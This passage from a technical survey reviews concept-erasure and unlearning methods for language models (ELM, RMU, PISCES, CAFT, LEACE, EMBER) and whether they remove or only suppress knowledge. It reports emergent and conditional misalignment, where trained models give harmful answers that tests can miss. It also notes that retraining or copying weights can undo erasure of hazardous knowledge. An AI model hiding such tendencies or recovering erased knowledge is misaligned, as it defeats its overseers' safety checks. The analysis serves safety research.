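Reverse perplexity is also a doubtful measure, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the targets of both the erase and fluency terms with random ones, the model scored 9.5, better than full ELM's 11.0, but its sample answer repeated the fragment "crefactor" with rising numbers. The measure does detect some failures. Without the fluency term, Zephyr-7B's reverse perplexity rose from 11.0 to 29.8 and its text became gibberish. Llama3-70B did not need the term and scored 4.3 without it.

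ELM's sample answers are mostly grammatical but often have little to do with the question. Asked about reverse genetics, the model produced a list of motivational quotations with doubtful attributions. Its answer about a protein in the Epstein–Barr virus drifted to computer viruses and to what "the novice writer" knew, apparently an echo of the training prompt. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks semantic coherence.

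Gandikota and colleagues also measured the length of activations on the hazardous text. Both RMU and ELM produced unusual lengths in the early layers. With ELM, the lengths returned to normal in the middle layers, but with RMU they stayed abnormal through the final layer. The researchers suspect that this persistent disruption harms RMU's fluency. An activation of normal length can still point in an unnatural direction, so the measurement does not show that ELM returns activations to the manifold.

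The Harry Potter erasure experiment compared ELM with RMU and WhoIsHarryPotter, an earlier method that retrains a model on altered text. All three methods started from Llama-2-7B Chat.

| Method | Harry Potter questions ↓ | MMLU ↑ | Reverse perplexity ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 47.0 | 3.6 |
| RMU | 51.0 | 44.2 | 3.7 |
| WhoIsHarryPotter | 58.6 | 43.1 | 3.4 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 | 3.4 |

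ELM removed the most, but about a third of the original margin above guessing remained. Gandikota and colleagues caution that RMU might do better here with a more thorough search for settings. The same may be true of some of the WMDP results, because they kept c at 6.5 in every run.

In a robustness test, a 5,000-step search found no string of characters that would make the erased model answer a hazardous question when added to the prompt. For the original models, the search found one within 200 steps.

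### Editing the weights that write the concept

Fine-tuning can change parameters unrelated to the concept. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* that this causes much of fine-tuning's collateral damage. Their method, PISCES, directly edits selected weights without retraining the model.

PISCES works on the feed-forward blocks. Each block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

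feedforward(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where the vectors v are stored in the weights and the input determines the coefficients a. A single vector often mixes several concepts. PISCES separates them with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Grant and colleagues used to rebuild activations from learned features. The edit has four steps.

1. Find the features for the concept. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it makes more or less likely. A feature that promotes "Hogwarts" and "Malfoy" is a candidate for Harry Potter, and a person checks the list.
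2. Measure how strongly each vector v contains each chosen feature, and select those above a fraction τ of the largest value.
3. In the selected vectors, replace the feature's value with −μ times that largest value.
4. Rebuild the vectors and put them back into the weights.

Suppose a feature's largest value in any vector is 2.5 and τ is 0.5. PISCES then edits every vector in which the value is at least 1.25, and with μ = 10 it sets that value to −25. Directional ablation would only set the component to zero, whereas PISCES reverses the concept, much as concept switching does with a large β. But the PISCES edit affects an activation only when the input gives an edited vector a non-zero coefficient. Directional ablation built into the weights changes what every block writes along the concept direction, on any text.

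Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium. After erasing each concept, they asked the models 50 open questions about it and had another language model mark the answers. They tried 100 settings for every method and concept and chose the best on separate validation data. In the table, 100 per cent is the original model's performance. "Related subjects" covers questions on neighbouring topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter.

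| Model | Method | Erased concept ↓ | Related subjects ↑ | MMLU ↑ | General coherence ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 |

PISCES has the lowest accuracy on the erased concepts in both models, but its lead over the runner-up is well within the margin of error. Its clearest advantage over ELM is on related subjects. In Llama, RMU almost matches PISCES and does better than ELM on every measure in the table. The ranking of RMU and ELM therefore depends on the models, the concepts and how carefully researchers tune each method.

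The scores in the coherence column come from general tasks, such as giving three steps for staying healthy, so they do not measure seamlessness. All three methods score at least 98 per cent. Yet when asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, the Gemma model edited with ELM produced a string of asterisks and quotation marks, and the one edited with RMU kept repeating that the question was "a bit of a riddle". The PISCES model answered "Lionel" instead of "Lucius", which is wrong but fluent. Other PISCES answers were odder. One referred to "legal grabbing" when the question was about legal gambling, and another called cannabis "cannibal".

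These are selected samples, and the comparison may be unfair to ELM. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the concept, specificity and general coherence, so they did not penalize settings that produced broken text about the concept. They also used values of η from 1,000 to 5,000, well above the 500 that Gandikota and colleagues chose.

PISCES depends on finding suitable features. For Harry Potter in Gemma, five features were enough to reduce accuracy to 4.5 per cent of its original level, even though the concept is made up of many separate facts. For uranium, the autoencoder had only broader features for nuclear topics, and 36.8 per cent of the original accuracy remained. Erasing concepts with many features tended to reduce the model's general ability more, probably because each rebuilt vector contains a small error. Erasing guns required 17 features and reduced MMLU performance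 to 84.9 per cent of the original.

### Ablation during training

In July 2025, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* combined ablation with training, whereas ELM only trains the model and PISCES only edits directions. Its method, CAFT, takes directions for concepts that a model should not rely on and projects them out of the activations while the model learns a new task, so the model has to learn the task without those directions.

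When the projection removes only one direction, it is directional ablation. It removes any change to an activation along that direction before the next layer receives it, so such a change cannot reduce the training error.

The main application of CAFT is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced such answers without any change to the training data. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the reduction was about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In Mistral-Small-24B, the reduction was about sixfold.

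CAFT's developers report no loss of performance on the trained task, which would be an advantage over some related methods. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that adding the unwanted trait during training, through steering or the prompt, makes the model worse at learning the narrow task.

The result suggests that a model can learn a task well while certain directions are projected out of its activations. But CAFT switches the projection off after training, so the finished model runs on complete activations, including in the tests that showed fewer misaligned answers. CAFT also prevents a model from acquiring a tendency, which may be much easier than removing knowledge acquired over its whole training.

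A more direct test of the case for retraining would be to leave the projection on permanently and train the remaining weights on ordinary text until the model's predictions recovered. If the broken text disappeared, the later layers would have learned to handle ablated activations. They might also learn to represent the concept in some other form, since doing so helps predict ordinary text.

### Fluent text and hidden knowledge

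Training a model to write fluently about an erased subject may teach it to avoid the subject while keeping the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that many methods suppress the expression of knowledge instead of removing it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which training leaves the neurons that supply the knowledge intact and strengthens others that counteract them.

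This objection applies particularly to ELM. Its erase and fluency terms depend only on the model's output probabilities, so they don't penalize knowledge that stays inside the model. The fluency training also teaches the model to acknowledge the concept and change the subject, which is close to teaching it to refuse. Gandikota and colleagues reply that their probes score near chance at every layer of Zephyr-7B and that the adversarial prompts failed. Those results make simple concealment less likely, but the probes are linear and could miss knowledge that is encoded nonlinearly. When the researchers retrained the erased model on the original hazardous texts, its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.7 to 42.2 per cent.

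*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) considers knowledge erased if no prompt or trigger can recover it without changing the weights. It therefore counts RMU as erasure, while accepting that light retraining can bring some knowledge back. This offers limited support to ELM because RMU, unlike ELM, does not train a model to write fluently about the erased subject.

PISCES has no fluency objective, so it does not reward evasive answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it removes knowledge more thoroughly because it edits the weights that encode the concept. They report that retraining on related text restored less of the knowledge after PISCES than after ELM or RMU. But PISCES gives the concept's features large negative values, which could also suppress knowledge stored elsewhere, such as in the attention blocks that it leaves unchanged.

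The best evidence that CAFT's projection did more than mask a misaligned tendency during training is that the models stayed much less misaligned after the projection was switched off. Tests on general questions could still miss a tendency that appears only in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this problem with other training methods, including one that adds a prompt requesting the bad behaviour during training and removes it afterwards.

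## Does linear erasure remove knowledge?

A model retrained with ELM may still hold knowledge that it no longer expresses. The same may be true after linear erasure, which guarantees only that the classes have equal average activations. Other information that distinguishes the classes can survive the edit, and much of it does for attributes such as gender. Fewer experiments test linear edits on bodies of facts, but they suggest that much of the knowledge stays in the model.

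### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose that activations vary along some direction with a mean of 0 in both classes, but with a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. The averages are equal, so the concept is linearly guarded. Values far from zero still come mostly from class B. If both classes follow normal distributions and are equally common, B is the better guess when

x²/2 − x²/18 > ln 3, which means |x| > 1.57

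This rule is right for 88 per cent of class A and 60 per cent of class B, or about 74 per cent overall. A linear probe trained on this direction with a standard loss does no better than chance. The best single cut-off, with A on one side and B on the other, is right about 62 per cent of the time.

Real activations contain such differences too. Avitan and colleagues found that nonlinear probes still beat the majority guess by about 18 points on average after LEACE.

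*Kernelized Concept Erasure* was an early attempt to close this gap. It applies RLACE's game between eraser and probe to nonlinear features of the vectors, defined by a kernel. The features of a degree-2 polynomial kernel, for example, include all products of two entries. A small neural network then learns to map the edited features back to ordinary vectors.

Kernel-based erasure worked against the kernel it was trained on, but not against others. Before the edit, classifiers using any of the kernels could predict gender from GloVe word vectors with over 99 per cent accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel and settings averaged 59 per cent, but one using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98 per cent. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97 per cent whichever kernel the eraser had used, and it did just as well after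 linear erasure, so the nonlinear erasers gave no extra protection against it.

Newer methods do much better. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to compress each activation into a code z, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from z and the concept label c. The training loss is

(reconstruction error) + λ × (statistical dependence between z and c)

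The decoder receives the label separately, so the code z need not contain it. The second term penalizes z for containing the concept, using the same dependence measure as Obliviator. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, then z contains everything in the activation except the concept.

The proof assumes that the rest of the activation's content is independent of the concept. This assumption fails in the paper's test biographies, where gender and profession are associated. Training also may not achieve perfect reconstruction or independence. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from its results with probes.

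Those results are strong. On BERT's representations of the biographies, a probe predicted gender with about 56 per cent accuracy, close to the majority-class rate of 54, while a profession classifier kept about 74 per cent accuracy. At a similar level of gender leakage, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56 per cent without profession labels and 61 with them. The probes had five hidden layers, and Simai and colleagues reported the most accurate of three training runs, so the probes are less likely to have simply failed to learn than those in the MANCE experiments. However, they also selected the best of five erasers by its results. With Llama-3.2-1B, gender accuracy was still about 63 per cent.

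The rest of the language model can't use the code z directly. The decoder can turn z back into an activation, but only if it receives a concept label. In a steering experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Simai and colleagues replaced each final-layer activation with a version decoded as non-toxic, and perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the concept did similar damage, so they attribute the damage to reconstruction error. Adding only the difference between the two decoded versions to the original activation kept the text fluent, but this steers the model without removing the original activation's content.

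### Attributes that remain readable within groups

Simai and colleagues also found that a prompt's topic alone predicts with 71 per cent accuracy whether the prompt is toxic. An eraser that preserves the topic cannot bring a toxicity probe's accuracy much below 71 per cent, even if it removes all other information about toxicity. A probe score above chance can therefore reflect information that the eraser was supposed to keep.

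He and colleagues separate the two by testing within groups that share a task label. They had proved that an eraser cannot always guard a concept both overall and within such groups, but not how much this matters in practice. To measure that, they used 19,237 chest X-rays and embeddings (one vector per image) from a medical image model. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so 39 per cent of the images with a collapsed lung show one, compared with 1 per cent of the rest.

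The reported scores are the probability that a classifier scores a random image with a tube above a random image without one, where 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as the theorem guarantees. A classifier tested on new images scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, that classifier still scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. The embeddings therefore still reveal information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, which an auditor might miss by comparing only 0.804 with 0.886.

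TC-LEACE, a proposed alternative to LEACE, equalizes the class averages within each diagnosis instead of across all patients. It left about the same leakage within groups as LEACE (0.767) but reduced task performance much less. A linear classifier for collapsed lungs scored 0.907 on the original embeddings, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. Most of the remaining leakage is nonlinear, so neither edit removes it.

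Even perfect erasure from one vector can leave the attribute recoverable. He and colleagues give the example of a task label and an attribute that are independent coin flips, with an embedding that records only whether they match. The attribute can't be predicted from the embedding alone, but it can be worked out exactly from the embedding and the task label together. Their experiments cover only image models, but in a language model, an attention block can bring in a person's profession from another token's activation and combine it with what remains in the edited one. This could recover an attribute that a probe on one activation at a time would miss.

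### Probes that learn the wrong feature

Besides removing too little, an edit can remove something other than the concept, because a probe learns any feature that helps predict the label. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the concept's own features would be enough for a perfect probe.

The argument depends on the margin, the distance from a probe's decision boundary to the nearest data point. When a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly, standard training tends towards the boundary with the largest margin. If an unrelated task feature agrees with the concept for the points nearest the boundary, giving that feature some weight increases the margin.

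For example, suppose that the first entry of an activation encodes the concept and the second encodes a task, with the sign of each entry giving the class. Concept class A has activations at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and concept class B at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first entry classifies all four points correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both entries equally also classifies them correctly, but with a margin of √2, so training favors it. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1).

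| Activation | Concept class | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| (3, −1) | A | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | B | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (−3, 1) | B | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |

After INLP, two activations no longer show their task label, and the other two still show the concept. A second round of INLP would delete the one remaining dimension. LEACE uses class averages, which differ only in the first entry, so here it hides the concept completely and leaves the task entry unchanged.

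LEACE loses this advantage when the concept and the task are associated across the whole dataset, as gender and nursing were in the earlier example. The difference between the class averages then includes some information about the task. Kumar and colleagues expect similar failures from any method based on probing classifiers, but they tested INLP and adversarial training, not LEACE.

The experiments used task classifiers trained on texts that all had the same concept value, so that the classifiers did not use the concept. Removing the concept should not affect such a classifier. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were associated in the data used for erasure. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the concepts,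 accuracy fell below 60 per cent when the concept was associated with the task label in that data.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, INLP was used to remove sentence length from a classifier that detected number words and originally ignored length. When the two labels agreed in 80 per cent of the texts, INLP had already made the classifier depend on length by the time accuracy first dropped. Changing the length then shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

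These results weaken the common inference that a language model was using a concept if its performance drops after erasure. A random-direction control does not rule out damage to task features, because a random direction rarely coincides with one. Kumar and colleagues recommend a better control, applying the same eraser to a model known not to use the concept and checking that nothing changes.

When erasure has little effect on behaviour, the model may still be using the concept, but along a different direction from the one the probe found. In an early informal experiment on GPT-2, removing the direction of a linear gender classifier from a middle layer hardly changed the generated text, and a new classifier could still predict gender with 90 per cent accuracy, down from 95. Removing a single direction found by RLACE reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent and sometimes made the model write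 "she" where "he" was appropriate. The two directions were about 53 degrees apart.

The classifier probably used a direction along which the classes separate cleanly even though their averages are close together, while the averages differed more along RLACE's direction. The same was true in the earlier two-entry example, where the best probe's weights lay along (4, 25) but the class averages differed along (1, 1). The GPT-2 evidence is a few prompts and some sample completions, which illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, removing RLACE's direction harmed text on every subject, so a large effect doesn't prove that a direction is specific to the concept either.

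### Facts in the weights and token embeddings

Unlike gender, a body of facts has no obvious pair of classes whose activations can be averaged. A model also stores facts in its weights, which an edit to the activations doesn't change. Even an edit to the weights may miss some of the places where the facts are stored.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that one such place is the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector for every token. Their method, EMBER, approximates the vectors of the tokens in a set of texts as sums of shared features, each of which applies to only 1 per cent of those tokens. It selects features that are much stronger in tokens found only in text about the concept than in tokens found only in ordinary text, and a language model checks the selection. EMBER then subtracts those features from the concept's tokens:

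new vector = old vector − δ × (sum of the token's concept features)

With δ = 1, the edit removes exactly the concept's component in the approximation. If the vector for "Hogwarts" contained a Harry Potter feature with weight 0.8, δ = 1 would bring that weight to zero and δ = 2 would reverse it to −0.8. Suslik and colleagues found that values above 1 often worked better. For each concept, the edit changes at most 174 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 86 in Gemma-2-2B.

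The experiment covered 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, with 50 test questions each. The comparison includes a version of directional ablation that removes concept directions from the feed-forward weights, which makes it one of the more direct tests of whether linear erasure removes facts. A control replaced the same token vectors with the average of all token vectors. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25 per cent on multiple choice.

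| Model | Edit | Multiple choice ↓ | Written answers ↓ | Related subjects, multiple choice ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 73.3 | 52.3 | 89.2 |
| | Directional ablation | 43.7 | 12.9 | 69.9 |
| | EMBER | 49.4 | 25.3 | 86.4 |
| | Average token vector | 62.8 | 29.6 | 87.6 |
| | Ablation + EMBER | 37.7 | 9.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 84.4 | 67.1 | 92.4 |
| | Directional ablation | 43.8 | 10.7 | 75.1 |
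| | EMBER | 45.8 | 35.8 | 85.4 |
| | Average token vector | 69.6 | 40.9 | 88.4 |
| | Ablation + EMBER | 29.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 |

After directional ablation, the models could rarely write a correct answer, but they could still recognize many. Llama kept about a third of its original margin above guessing, and Gemma kept almost two-fifths. Scores on related subjects also fell by 17 to 19 points.

EMBER edits few tokens but has a large effect, which Suslik and colleagues take as evidence that embeddings hold knowledge of the concept. The control suggests a further explanation. Giving all the edited tokens the same average vector removes everything that distinguishes them, yet Llama still answered 69.6 per cent of the questions correctly. EMBER leaves the tokens distinguishable but lowers accuracy to 45.8 per cent, so missing information in the embeddings cannot explain the difference. EMBER may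 instead give the later layers misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, particularly when δ is above 1 and the edit reverses the concept. The later layers could then still store the facts, but the model would no longer connect them with the question. When asked who the main character in Harry Potter is, a Gemma model edited with ablation and EMBER asked for context.

EMBER also leaves an intact copy of the original vectors in Gemma. The model normally uses the same matrix for its input and output, but EMBER edits only the input side. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the weights could copy the output matrix back to the input and bypass the edit.

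### Relearning as a measure of what remains

Researchers use relearning tests to check whether an edited model retains knowledge it no longer shows. They briefly train the model on text about the concept, then repeat the questions they asked before this training. If accuracy rises much more than the text could explain, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

A method that initially appears successful can fail this test. RMU lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy to 22.8 per cent, slightly below guessing, but training on a small set of paragraphs about each concept raised it to 70 per cent. With CRISP, which trains a model to suppress internal features linked to the concept, accuracy rose from 36.9 to 76 per cent after the same training. Adding EMBER reduced accuracy after retraining to 47 per cent for RMU and 52 per cent for CRISP. When directional ablation was combined with EMBER,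 accuracy rose by only about 6 points, to 35 per cent.

The RMU result is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, although some of the increase may come from facts in the paragraphs. The small increase after ablation and EMBER could mean either that the facts are gone or that the edited embeddings still prevent the model from using them. The second explanation would be especially plausible if the training left the embedding matrix unchanged, as training with low-rank adapters usually does.

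Suslik and colleagues also left PISCES out of their main comparison because it suppresses written answers and does poorly on multiple choice. Two of them helped develop PISCES, so its exclusion counts against the earlier claim that PISCES removes knowledge more thoroughly than other methods.

### Telling suppression from erasure

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to distinguish suppression from erasure without retraining. Their method finds a direction for a real person or other entity and ablates it from an activation whenever the component along it is unusually large. It then trains low-rank adapters to reproduce the resulting refusals, so that the ablation can be switched off.

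The direction may partly capture what all natural text has in common, not just what is specific to the entity. Mahmood and colleagues compute it by comparing activations on text about the entity with synthetic vectors made from random noise, rather than with activations on text about other entities.

Mahmood and colleagues classify the finished models using two measurements. The first is the share of answers that mention the entity's name. The second, EL10, summarizes how much probability the model gives the name in the first steps of its answer. If at most 5 per cent of answers mention the name, they call the result "true erasure" when EL10 is below 1 and "obfuscation" when it is above 1. Four of the nine models showed true erasure, three showed obfuscation, and two mentioned the name in more than 5 per cent of answers. The researchers conclude that standard models consistently achieve true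 erasure whatever their size, but in their results a Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed obfuscation, with an EL10 of 3.06.

The distinction between suppression and erasure is useful, but these two measurements cannot establish it. Both test whether the model is about to produce a name, and the training directly penalizes the probability of name tokens. A model could therefore score well on both and still recognize the facts in a multiple-choice question or recover them after brief training. Mahmood and colleagues describe the classification as a heuristic.

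### What would settle the question

A test that finds surviving knowledge is generally more informative than one that finds none. If a nonlinear probe predicts a concept better than it could from known associations alone, the activations contain information about the concept, though the model may not use it. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not recover the concept at that layer.

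Changes in behaviour should be judged against a model that never had the knowledge. Mahmood and colleagues do this on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, by comparing their edited model with one trained without the facts to be forgotten. They report that the two are very close, with a score of 0.99 out of 1. But the score compares the models' answers, so it could miss knowledge that the edited model still holds but doesn't express.

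A relearning test with unrelated, invented facts would be more decisive. Researchers could teach the facts to one copy of a model, leave another copy untaught, and apply the same linear edit to both. They would then train both copies on half of the facts, with every weight free to change, and test them on the other half. Because the facts are unrelated, learning one half would not help with the other. If the copy originally taught all the facts did better on the test, the edit must have left knowledge behind. If the two copies performed equally under different training methods, that would be strong evidence that the edit had removed the knowledge.

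## Do unnatural activations cause the damage?

Models sometimes write broken text after linear erasure, and the same edits often produce unnatural activations, but the unnatural activations may not cause the broken text. An edit may also destroy information the model needed, or push the activation in a direction that later layers respond to very strongly. Separating these causes requires a measure of how unnatural an activation is, and the common measures can give conflicting results for the same edit.

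### Measuring distance from natural activations

One measure is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which allows for the natural spread in each direction:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Mahalanobis distance from the mean detects the unnecessary shift caused by ablating relative to the origin. In the earlier two-entry example, the activation (15, 0) starts at a distance of 1. Ablation relative to the origin moves it to (7.5, −7.5), at a distance of 3.8, while LEACE moves it to a distance of 0.93. LEACE can never increase this distance because, after whitening, its edit is an orthogonal projection, which cannot lengthen a vector. The measure would therefore never flag a LEACE edit, however strange the resulting activation was.

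An activation's distance to its nearest neighbours in a stored sample of natural activations can reveal gaps in the middle of the natural region. But this distance depends on the sample. Close neighbours mostly come from the same word, so a natural activation for a rare word could be far from everything in the sample. Edited activations need to be compared with natural activations that aren't in the sample, since these also lie some distance from it.

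Other measures compare whole sets of activations. Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, and Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used the Fréchet distance, which compares only the means and covariances of two sets. The usual formula is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

A few extreme activations hardly affect the distance between the distributions of edited and natural activations if the rest are ordinary. The distance can also be large when every edited activation is natural, because the edit has changed how often each kind occurs.

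The table shows three of these measures for the earlier circle example, in which LEACE moves the activation at (1, 0) to the centre and the alternative edit moves it along the circle to (0, 1).

| Measure | Before editing | LEACE | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from the mean, for (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Distance to the nearest natural activation, for (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
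| Fréchet distance, for the whole set | 0 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

LEACE moves activations off the circle, while sliding keeps them on it. Only the distance to the nearest natural activation shows this difference. LEACE looks slightly more natural than sliding when measured by Fréchet distance.

A fourth approach is to train a generative model of activations and measure how well an edited activation fits it. Luo and colleagues trained such models on a billion activations from web text. They suggest that a high loss could flag unusual activations, but they did not test this. Their models treat each token separately, so they cannot detect an activation that is ordinary in itself but impossible after the preceding words. The models also reproduce the distribution of natural activations imperfectly. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Fréchet distance between generated and natural activations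 was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of natural ones.

None of these measures accounts for how the later layers respond. An edit inside the behavioural null-space leaves the model's output unchanged, however far it moves the activation.

### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

By the strictest test, an activation is natural only if some prompt produces exactly that activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (April 2026) proved that steered activations almost surely fail this test.

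The proof takes two prompts and steers the model on one of them. The squared distance between the steered activation and the other prompt's natural activation is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The proof constructs one set of weights for which the distance is above zero, so the distance is above zero for random weights with probability one. An earlier result extends this conclusion to trained models by showing that a finite number of training steps preserves this kind of property.

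The theorem covers steering vectors computed as a difference of means, which is the usual method. Someone could choose a vector that makes the activations match another prompt's at one token, but they would almost surely differ at the next token.

We can infer little about damage from this result. Prompts produce only a countable set of activations, so almost any shift misses all of them. The theorem applies even to a shift a billionth as long as the activation, which would have no visible effect on the text. A similar argument would probably cover directional ablation and have the same limitation. The important question is how far the shifted activation is from the nearest one a prompt can produce, which the paper leaves to future work.

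Its experiments give some indication of that size. They used two steering vectors, with ten prompts each, on three models of about half a billion to one billion parameters. A search tried every token in the vocabulary at each position for one that reproduced the recorded activation. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first position. The tokens that came closest to matching the steered activations usually spelled out the original prompt, even when the steering was strong.

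Steering therefore seems to move an activation away from its own prompt without bringing it near another. Because the original activation is natural, the distance from the steered activation to the nearest natural one can be at most the distance steering moved it. These results suggest that the distance may often be close to that limit, though the search only built prompts of the same length, one token at a time, and could have missed closer ones. The same limit applies to erasure, which is a reason to keep the edit small.

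### When erasure conflicts with naturalness

Even the smallest edit that erases a concept can leave the natural region if ordinary text never produces a neutral value along the concept direction. Suppose the coordinates along that direction are around −3 for one class of text and +3 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the coordinate is unrelated to the rest of the activation, LEACE sets it to the shared mean, 0, for every text, which is six standard deviations from each class's mean. If the coordinates in each class are normally distributed, only about one natural activation in a billion reaches or crosses 0.

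An edit could avoid the gap by moving every activation to the cluster at +3. This also hides the class, but it gives half the texts the other class's signal, which Li and Janson call spoofing, and it doubles the mean squared displacement, from 9.25 to 18. Assigning each text to a cluster at random has the same two drawbacks. No edit in this example can hide the class, keep the coordinate natural and avoid giving later layers the wrong class signal.

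The conflict is weaker if activations from other texts fall in the gap. A model that separates biographies of men and women into two clusters may place weather reports near zero. A coordinate of zero would then be natural on its own, though perhaps not when combined with the rest of a biography's activation. Whether an erased activation counts as unnatural therefore depends on which texts it is compared with.

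Researchers could easily miss the problem with standard measures. Measured from the overall mean, the edited coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so it looks typical. Measuring from the class mean does not help much in a large model. With 4,096 normally distributed entries, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. Moving one coordinate by six of its own standard deviations adds only about 35, so researchers would need to check the edited direction separately.

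### Curved and straight steering paths

Steering experiments provide the most direct evidence that unnatural activations affect a model's output. If natural activations lie along a curve, steering in a straight line between two of them passes through unnatural activations, while steering along the curve does not.

In May 2026, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers averaged the activations for each correct answer at layer 28 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then chose 50 points along the straight or curved path from one answer to another, replaced the model's activation with each point, and recorded the next-token probabilities.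 The straight path is ordinary steering, since it adds increasing multiples of the difference between two averages.

To score how natural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve through the probabilities that the unedited model gives. They measured the distance of each steered output p from the nearest point q on this curve as

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when p and q are identical. The table shows this distance accumulated along the path, so lower values are more natural.

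| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path scored 2.8 times lower on average. Probability moved smoothly from one day to the next along the curved path, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight one.

The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve. The paths they found resembled the curved path more than a straight line does. For weekdays, they matched it with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

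These experiments test steering, but they are also relevant to erasure. The average activations for the seven weekdays form a loop. LEACE would move all seven averages to their common mean, inside the loop, and a straight steering path between opposite days passes through much the same area. Near the midpoint of straight paths, the model sometimes gave unrelated tokens more total probability than it gave any single answer.

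However, the paths differ in the information they provide as well as in how natural they are. The curve passes through the averages for the intermediate days, so every point on it represents a day or a blend of two neighbouring days. The middle of a straight path is a mixture of distant days, and the model may produce odd probabilities there because the mixture gives it no usable answer, rather than because the activation is unnatural. The test also measures only next-token probabilities, so it does not show whether the model would write broken text.

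Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar side effect in a more controlled task. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict the next number with about the right mean and spread. They then steered it from a mean of 300 towards 700. When steering in a straight line brought the predicted mean to 500, the predictions were much too spread out. Steering along the curve of natural activations kept the spread closer to the correct value.

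But predictions can also be wide in a natural state. When the mean of the numbers in an ordinary list jumped from 300 to 700, the unedited model's predictions spread out too, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight push may have produced something like this ordinary uncertainty.

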